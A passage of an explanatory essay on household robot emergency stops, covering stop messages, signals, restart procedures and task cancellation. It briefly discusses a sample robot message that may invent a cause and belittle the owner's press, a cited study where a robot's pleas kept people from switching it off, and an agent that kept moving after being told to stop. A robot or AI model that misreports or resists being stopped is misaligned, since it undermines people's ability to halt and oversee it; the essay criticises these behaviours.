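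If a camera had reported a fault before someone pressed the stop button, the message could mention the fault without calling it the cause. In all other cases the message would be "Cause unknown." Without that option the software would have to guess the cause, though a manufacturer might want to remove it because it makes the product sound incompetent.

Fixed sentences are stiff, can't answer follow-up questions and will be wrong if the record is wrong. A language model could still help write them before the robot goes on sale. Ekpo and colleagues had three current models write 24 help requests, and 57.5% of players without the extra information succeeded with them. The figure for human-written requests was 47.9%, but it came from a separate group of players. A manufacturer could test a model's drafts on people who had never seen the robot, then fix the wording.

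Once the danger is over, the owner could also ask a language model in the app about the stop. The app should show the stop record beside each answer and label any explanation of the cause as a guess.

### Telling someone that the press was unnecessary

The robot can't determine that a stop was unnecessary, because the owner may have seen a child that the robot's cameras missed. Even if the message "No obstacle detected. This stop was not necessary." were true, it might make the owner wait longer before pressing the button next time.

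No published study seems to have tested whether such a message makes people slower to stop a robot. There is indirect evidence from hospitals, where nurses can call a rapid response team when a patient gets worse. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* discusses a review that linked nurses' reluctance to call the team to their fear of criticism for "incorrect" calls. Dismissive responses from team members added to that fear. In *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System*, a nurse said colleagues avoided calling a doctor who looked "frustrated and annoyed". The effect may be weaker for robot owners at home, who don't work in a hierarchy as nurses do.

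Fear of false alarms can also affect how people behave at home. Fleming and Brayne quote a woman whose mother refused to have a personal alarm because she thought it would keep going off by mistake. The mother often left her kitchen and bathroom lights off, in case she pulled the alarm cord instead of the light switch.

A complaint from the robot could discourage people from stopping it, even if the complaint didn't mention a mistake. In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, pleas from a Nao robot kept some people from switching it off. "I was almost finished" is a milder objection, but it doesn't belong in a stop message either.

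There is a reasonable case for telling owners when they pressed the stop button too early, because someone who learns that the robot had already begun to brake may feel calmer around it and interrupt fewer chores. The stop record can give this fact without judgment, for example "The robot began to slow down 0.4 seconds before the press." The owner can look it up later, but the robot should not announce it in front of a frightened family. It also should not praise every press, because a toddler would soon press the button just to hear it.

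### Lights, sounds, speech and screens

The robot first has to show that the press worked. The button holder in the dance workshop was unsure whether it had, although the arm had frozen with a loud clunk. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) recommends a sound or visual signal to acknowledge a stop request. A walking robot needs two signals because it takes about a second to stop. A light could flash as soon as someone presses the button and turn steady once the robot is standing still.

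| Channel | Frightened owner | Deaf owner | Child alone at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Confirms the press at a glance, but can't explain that the pan is hot | Works if it is visible from every side | The child may not know what it means |
| Sound | Confirms the press to someone looking at the child | A vibrating wristband could replace it | May frighten the child |
| Speech | Good for one or two short instructions | A screen has to show the same words | The best channel, if the words are simple |
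| Screen on the robot | Hard to read while holding a child | Good for instructions in letters large enough to read from two metres away | Works only if the child can read |
| Phone message | Suits details that can wait | Good for details, with vibration | Can inform a parent who is out |

In an experiment reported in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024), 24 people preferred speech to visual and other non-verbal cues because it seemed more human. This preference doesn't show that they would act faster on speech. People may also ignore a spoken warning from a robot that has just walked towards a child. A preliminary study by Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian found a tendency for people to act on a hazard warning more often if the robot had seemed socially credible. The robot should therefore show an urgent warning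 on the screen and the owner's phone as well as speaking it.

A child alone at home is the hardest case, because a message like "Please get a grown-up" doesn't help. The call button should be on a wall or a wristband, since a button on the robot would bring the child closer to the hot pan. The child also shouldn't have to ask the robot to call someone, because a frightened five-year-old might give up if it keeps misunderstanding. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), a study of how children deal with a robot that repeatedly fails to understand them, the children had to ask the robot to call the researcher back into the room.

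The robot may not know that the child is alone, so its separate phone module should send a short notification to the parents' phones after every stop. The notification would be silent, with the same wording each time, and would not be a call for help.

### Two messages for the soup scene

A poor message, which the robot speaks aloud, might be:

> Oh no, it looks like someone stopped me! I had already seen your little one and was slowing down, so there was nothing to worry about. Unfortunately, the soup will now get cold and you may lose your delivery slot. Everything is safely paused. Would you like me to carry on?

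A better spoken message would be:

> Stopped. I am holding a hot pan. Keep children away. I can no longer hear falls. Check on Grandpa.

The screen on the robot would add:

> To take the pan, put on oven gloves, lift it slightly and say "let go". My motors are still on to keep me standing. The remote operator is disconnected. Recording has ended.

The owner's phone would show the rest:

> Groceries, €60: not paid, on hold. Message about the ladder: not sent. Cause of the problem: unknown.

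At 150 words a minute, the poor message takes about 20 seconds and never mentions that the pan is hot. The better one gives that warning within three seconds and ends after eight. It also tells people to keep children away. The robot includes that sentence whenever it stops with a hot load, whether or not it has seen a child.

In the poor message, the claim that the robot had already seen the child may be invented, and "nothing to worry about" implies that the owner overreacted. The better message lists the cause as unknown. The poor one also presents the cold soup and the lost delivery slot as consequences of pressing the button, while the better one only reports the state of the order. It does so on the phone because guests don't need to know what the family buys or who it writes to.

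"Everything is safely paused" is false, because the motors are running and nothing is listening for the grandfather. The better messages include both facts and what to do about him. The instruction for the pan is precise because vague requests often failed in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues. The robot's fingers open only after the owner lifts the pan, so a child who shouts "let go" can't make the robot drop it.

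The last question in the poor message offers a restart, and a shaken parent might say yes before anyone has checked the robot. The better message leaves out that offer.

A manufacturer could test both versions of the message on parents who had never used the robot, with a doll as the child and cold water in the pan. It could record how soon they moved the doll, whether they took the pan safely and how many went to check on the grandfather. A week later, it could stage a second danger to see whether those who had heard the poor message took longer to press stop.

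## Restarting the robot and its unfinished tasks

Once the child is safe and an adult has taken the pan, getting the robot back to work involves four separate steps, though most people would expect it to carry on once they twist the stop button until it pops up. A robot that combines these steps may move before anyone is ready.

### Four acts that look like one

Releasing the emergency stop button is purely mechanical. Resetting the stop clears the latch in the safety controller, but the robot stays still until a separate restart command allows it to move. Continuing the old task means finishing what the robot was doing when someone pressed stop.

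On a robot with one button, releasing the button also resets the stop, because under ISO 13850 people reset the stop by disengaging the device. With several buttons, release and reset can be separate steps, as on the Care-O-bot 4 at Robot House, where the University of Hertfordshire studies home robots. Robot House's *Initialisation and recovery* tells users to release every button, including the wireless one, wait for the words "emergency button released", and then press two buttons on the remote controller together. The robot names each component as it starts up, then announces "go". In a family home, the wireless button might still be pressed in under a sofa cushion, so the screen should show which button is keeping the robot stopped.

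Releasing the button, resetting the robot and restarting it are separate steps because each depends on different knowledge. Before releasing the button, someone has to know that the danger is over. The reset depends on working safety functions, which the robot can test better than its owner can. Before the restart, someone must check that nobody is in the way, and only the household knows whether it still wants the old task done. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between reaching a safe state, making the task possible again and resuming it, and warns that success at one doesn't guarantee the next.

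Manufacturers use "reset" and "restart" differently. Opentrons uses "reset" for a touchscreen confirmation, after which its laboratory robot moves to its home position. Under the definitions used here, that is a restart. Manufacturers of household robots could avoid the confusion by labelling the command "Let the robot move".

Restarting a robot can be simpler after a protective stop than after an emergency stop. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes an arm that resumes work when the user pushes it, as long as its tool is inside a zone set up for working with people. In a home, a dog could push the arm, so a push should not be enough to restart a robot after an emergency stop.

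### A destination from before the stop

Robot House warns that the Care-O-bot's navigation software may still have a destination set when someone releases the emergency stop. If so, the robot immediately tries to reach it. Users should clear the area before releasing the stop and, if in doubt, restart the navigation software. Robot House's *Releasing the emergency stop* gives nearly the same warning for an older robot.

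This probably happens because the stop blocks the motors but leaves the navigation program running, so the program's next command reaches the motors when the block ends. This would break ISO's rule that a reset must not start the machine. Researchers can work around the problem because they know the navigation software exists, but a family can't. In the soup scene, the old destination is the dining table, where the child may now be sitting.

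The same fault can occur when a user tells the robot to stop instead of pressing a button. In a demonstration described in *HODAgent* (2026), a user told a humanoid on its way to an entrance to stop, cancel the movement and wait for a new request. A comparison system built on ReAct, a common method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, walked to the entrance anyway. HODAgent stopped and continued only when asked. This was one recorded run, so it doesn't show how often the error happens.

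An old plan can also be wrong about how far the robot got. Yaskawa's *Playback* says that after an ordinary hold, an industrial arm continues from where it stopped. But after an emergency stop at high speed, the arm may be two or three steps behind the one displayed, and Yaskawa warns that it could hit the workpiece when it restarts. A household robot might similarly have "pan on table" in its plan while still holding the pan.

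One remedy, described in *Physical AI*, is to give each batch of commands an expiry time and withhold expired batches until the software has checked them again. A household robot should go further and delete every movement goal when someone presses stop. A manufacturer could test this by sending the robot towards the kitchen, stopping it, moving it to another room and resetting it. The robot fails if it moves before anyone gives a restart command.

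### Should an emergency stop cancel the task?

On Opentrons' robot, the user can resume or cancel a run after pausing it in software, but pressing the emergency stop always cancels it. Agilent's *Recovering from an emergency stop* requires users of another laboratory robot to run the whole protocol again, after removing any labware the robot might have dropped. Starting over can waste samples and hours of work.

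The argument for cancelling unfinished tasks in a home is that the room has changed since the robot made its plan. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give the example of a robot that is about to move a lamp when it notices the cord caught around a glass pitcher. It waits, and another task interrupts it. When it returns to the lamp, its earlier approval may be out of date and it may have forgotten the cord. After an emergency stop, another reason to cancel is that the person who stopped the robot may have objected to the task itself.

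Robots are getting better at continuing after a disturbance. *PRTS* (2026) reports experiments in which people moved objects about five times per task while a robot was working, and the robot consistently adjusted to the changes and finished. In one test, they moved a gear back after the robot had completed an assembly, and the robot installed it again. The same behaviour would be wrong in the soup scene. If the father puts the pan at the back of the counter, out of the child's reach, such a robot might carry it to the table again, because it can see that the pan has moved but not that he wants it to stay there.

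The robot-assistance system in *CarryOn* (2026) automatically resumes the original instruction after a recovery, even if the fallback movement failed. That may be reasonable when a robot corrects its own mistake, but after an emergency stop it would take the decision to resume away from the person who pressed the button.

Cancelling many chores loses little work. A robot can look at a half-folded pile of laundry, for example, and fold the rest as a new task. The hazards an unfinished task leaves behind are a better objection to cancelling than lost work, which is the usual one. If someone stops the robot while it is stirring a sauce, the stove stays on, and deleting "make the sauce" might delete the only reminder about the stove. A bath may be filling, or an iron may be face down on a shirt. Tsai and colleagues argue that cancelling a task does not undo its physical effects, and that the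 robot's safety duties should last until the surroundings are safe.

Cancelling unfinished tasks could also make people reluctant to press the emergency stop. To avoid this, the designers of the PR2, a two-armed research robot, made its stop easy to recover from, and ROS's *PR2 run stops* describes it as an "easy-to-use 'pause button'". Industry has since moved towards separate controls. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 standards for industrial robots add a "normal stop", partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. A home robot also needs an easy pause, but a frightened person will not take the time to choose between the two controls, so the emergency stop must be easy to recover from as well.

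The best default is probably to cancel the plan but keep a list of what it left unfinished. A stove left on would stay on the list until a sensor or a person confirmed that it was off, and the robot would announce it in its first spoken message. The owner should turn the stove off by hand without waiting for a restart. Opentrons' robot does something similar on a small scale. After a full reset, its gripper puts the lid of a measuring device back in place, even though the run is over.

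The robot's list of unfinished tasks has to be based on evidence. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. A record marked "cleaned" would not prove that the cloth was clean, so the robot should check the cloth or take another before wiping a light-coloured chair. Similarly, if the robot was stopped just after giving the grandfather his tablets, restarting the task could give him a second dose, much as a lost payment confirmation can lead to a duplicate charge. A person should first confirm what he has taken.

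An AI model that errs in one case out of four should not decide whether a task involving a hot stove is safe to continue. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) labels each step of a chore as interruptible at once, at the next safe point or only after it is finished. This works for new requests, but an emergency stop can't wait for a safe point. On 120 written test cases, the system's reaction to a new instruction matched the expected one 74.2% of the time.

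### From stopped to working

The table shows a restart as a series of states. Pressing stop returns the robot to the first state from any other state, but a robot that is out of service stays out of service.

| State | What the robot may do | What must happen next | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Balance, hold a load, run retained functions | People check for injuries, clear the area, take the load and release the buttons | Manual release: standard. Order of checks: proposal |
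| Testing | Test its safety functions and find its position without taking a step | All tests pass; if not, the robot goes out of service | Working safety functions: partly standard. Position check: proposal |
| Ready | Stay still and show the old tasks | Someone who can see the area gives a restart command | Separate command: standard. Task review and access code: proposals |
| Moving slowly | Give a warning, then move with empty hands | The owner requests a new task or approves an old one | Warning: EU law, if nobody can check the area. Slow start: proposal |
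| Working | Carry out approved tasks | The task ends or someone presses stop | Proposal |
| Out of service | Run retained functions only | A technician finds and repairs the fault | Proposal |

A humanoid that remains standing with its motors on after an emergency stop would depend on an exception in IEC 60204-1. *Physical AI* notes that the standard allows the power to stay on only where this prevents another hazard and the machine monitors its standstill.

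People should look for the reason for the stop before they touch the button. *About emergency stops*, from a safety manual for ABB's industrial robots, requires an inspection of the machine before anyone releases the stop. Next, people should deal with anything the robot is carrying, because starting to move can spill a liquid just as stopping can. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the software took the liquid into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was 5.3 degrees. Even a robot with such software should restart with empty hands, since nobody yet knows whether the fault is gone.

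*Manual reset function*, a forum post that quotes the standard ISO 13849-1, states that after a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a stop, a reset may succeed only if all safety functions are working. A household robot's self-test should extend this rule to its emergency stop, including every wireless button. The robot also has to work out where it is, because someone may have dragged it out of the hall. If it can't tell from its cameras without moving, the owner can choose the room on the screen.

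Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop & Recovery* describes a similar procedure for the four-legged RBQ. Users must keep people and animals at least two metres away, release the button, put a fallen robot back into its starting pose by hand, initialise it and check that every start-up item is green. Many owners could not lift a 30-kilogram humanoid into position, so it should be able to get up by itself, slowly and only after a restart command.

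Spending, messages and remote access stay on hold through all these states. Each has its own switch, because a robot that walks normally may still have faulty shopping software. But if the stop interrupted fall detection, the grandfather is at risk until it resumes, so it should restart as soon as it passes its own test, unless someone has switched the microphones off.

### Who may restart it

ISO 13850 requires a deliberate human act to release an emergency stop, but a four-year-old can do this by twisting the button. The restart command therefore needs more protection than the release. Husqvarna's *How to resume operation after pressing the STOP button on Automower® NERA* describes such protection on a consumer robot lawn mower. The app cannot restart the mower after someone presses its stop button. The user has to enter a PIN at the mower, choose whether it should park, mow or be steered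 from a phone, and confirm the choice.

A PIN would keep young children and most visitors from restarting the robot. By contrast, Stretch, a one-armed research robot, is stopped and released with the same button. Hello Robot's *Quick Start Guide* says that a tap pauses the main joints and holding the button for two seconds lets them move again. A toddler hanging on to the button could easily release the joints.

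The person who pressed stop often knows best what went wrong. If a guest pressed stop because she felt the robot hit her arm, and then went home, the owner might see nothing wrong and restart it. The screen should therefore ask whether the owner knows why someone pressed stop and, if not, suggest asking that person. The guest should not be able to prevent the restart, though, because someone in the household may depend on the robot.

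The owner can restart the robot and can give other adults a code. A babysitter's code might only allow the robot to move out of the way and sit down. Only the account holder, who may not be the owner, should be able to restore payments. Tsai and colleagues similarly argue that an exception to one permission rule should not weaken unrelated rules.

A PIN and a twist button are both barriers for a woman who can't use her arms. The robot could accept a spoken code or a switch on her wheelchair for the restart, but if a teenager has pressed the button on the robot's body, someone still has to release it. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that people may reset an emergency stop only at the device where it was triggered. An extra reset device can add a check but can't replace the reset at the original device. This rule protects a trapped person from a careless restart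 elsewhere, but it also leaves the woman waiting for help. A manufacturer should not sell a robot as her only means of eating or calling someone.

A remote operator should not be able to restart the robot alone. The European Union's Machinery Regulation lets remote supervisors start a machine only while they can see its working area and its protective devices work. A robot's own cameras give a poor view of that area and may miss a child behind its legs. The operator can help find the fault if the family lets them see the room, but someone in the room should give the restart command.

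Some research robots can already be released from an emergency stop remotely. In Hello Robot's user forum, a user named olaghattas asked how to stop and release Stretch remotely, and learned that a software command could do both. A home robot should let people stop it over the internet, but not release it.

A software update must not end a stop. The Machinery Regulation also forbids unexpected starts when power or a network connection returns, so the stop must stay latched through a reboot. The Care-O-bot is a good model because it can boot with its emergency stop already active. If an update arrives while the robot is stopped, the robot should repeat its tests and discard any approvals given before the update. Scheduled chores, which 1X offers on NEO, must also wait. A robot that has been off since noon should not start the afternoon's whole list as soon as someone enters a code.

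### Restarting from another room

The rule that Pilz describes is awkward in a flat. If the grandmother stops the robot with a button beside her bed, someone has to release that button in the bedroom, where they cannot see the robot in the kitchen. Releasing the button should therefore only make a restart possible, and a person in the kitchen would then give the command to restart.

EU machinery law requires that an operator can make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away or prevent the start. A home robot might beep for five seconds and then move at 0.25 metres per second, taking another eight seconds to cover two metres. Beeping would not help a baby on the floor, so someone should also look around the robot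 before restarting it.

Someone at work may want to restart the robot remotely because it is blocking a relative's way through the hall at home. The relative can give the restart command if they are able to. Otherwise, it is safer to send a neighbour than to rely on a camera image.

### Repeated and needless stops

Some robots need restarting often. Robot House lists several non-critical events that can trigger the Care-O-bot's emergency stop, including a person stepping too close while the robot is standing still and the wireless button losing its connection. A household with two such stops a day would restart the robot more than 700 times a year, and people would soon enter the code without looking. Events like these should cause a protective stop, which can end automatically when the way is clear or the connection returns. EU machinery law allows automatic restarts in automatic mode if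 they create no hazardous situation.

The best data on rushed confirmations comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. Firefox required more clicks, though the browsers also differed in other ways. A person standing beside a robot that has just frightened them may be more careful, at least the first few times.

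A confirmation that makes the owner look around the robot would be better than another "Are you sure?" prompt, which would probably not help much. For example, a small display on the robot's back could show two digits that the owner has to enter, so they would have to check the side they can't see from the front. Someone in a wheelchair might need a mirror or another person to read the digits, and the method would fail if the robot had stopped with its back against a wall.

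The robot should treat repeated stops during the same activity differently from unrelated stops. If people have stopped it twice while it was carrying hot food, it should refuse that activity until an adult has read the stop records. The whole robot should not lock after a third press, because a toddler could then disable it in ten seconds, and a hostile relative could use the limit against someone who depends on the robot.

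The robot should stay off until a technician has examined it if it hit or trapped someone, fell, kept moving after someone pressed the stop button, failed a safety test, or has a hot or swollen battery, or if a stranger may have controlled it. Service could take weeks, and the manufacturer might have closed, as the maker of the Moxie robot did, so families need another way to manage essential tasks. An unexplained stop alone is a weaker reason to keep the robot off, because many stops will have no clear explanation. If the stop record shows that the robot had begun to slow down before the owner pressed the button, its sensors had probably detected something in its path. If it had not slowed down, it may have failed to detect a child, and it should not walk near people again until someone has checked it.

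### Restart instructions for the soup scene

Suppose the record shows that the robot was already slowing down. It hasn't touched anyone, and it is still standing in the kitchen. Its screen could show these instructions one at a time:

> 1. Check that everyone is all right. Take the child to another adult in a different room. Keep pets out.
> 2. If the robot is still holding the pan, put on oven gloves, lift the pan slightly and say "let go". Put the pan out of a child's reach.
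> 3. Turn off the stove. Wipe up any soup, because the robot can slip.
> 4. If the robot hit someone or kept moving after you pressed stop, leave it off and call the service number.
> 5. Twist the red button until it pops up. The robot will stay still while it tests itself.
> 6. Look behind the robot. Enter the two numbers on its back, then your code.
> 7. Stand two metres away with the wireless stop in your hand. Press "Let the robot move". It will beep and then walk slowly to its charger.

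Only after the last step would the screen show the old tasks:

> Serving the soup: cancelled. Groceries, €60: on hold. Message about the ladder: not sent. Remote operator: disconnected.

There is no "continue all" button for these tasks. The account holder can check the basket and approve the €60 order, and the owner can finish or delete the message. If they do nothing, both stay on hold. The child stays in another room until the robot has reached its charger, so someone may have to carry the soup to the table.
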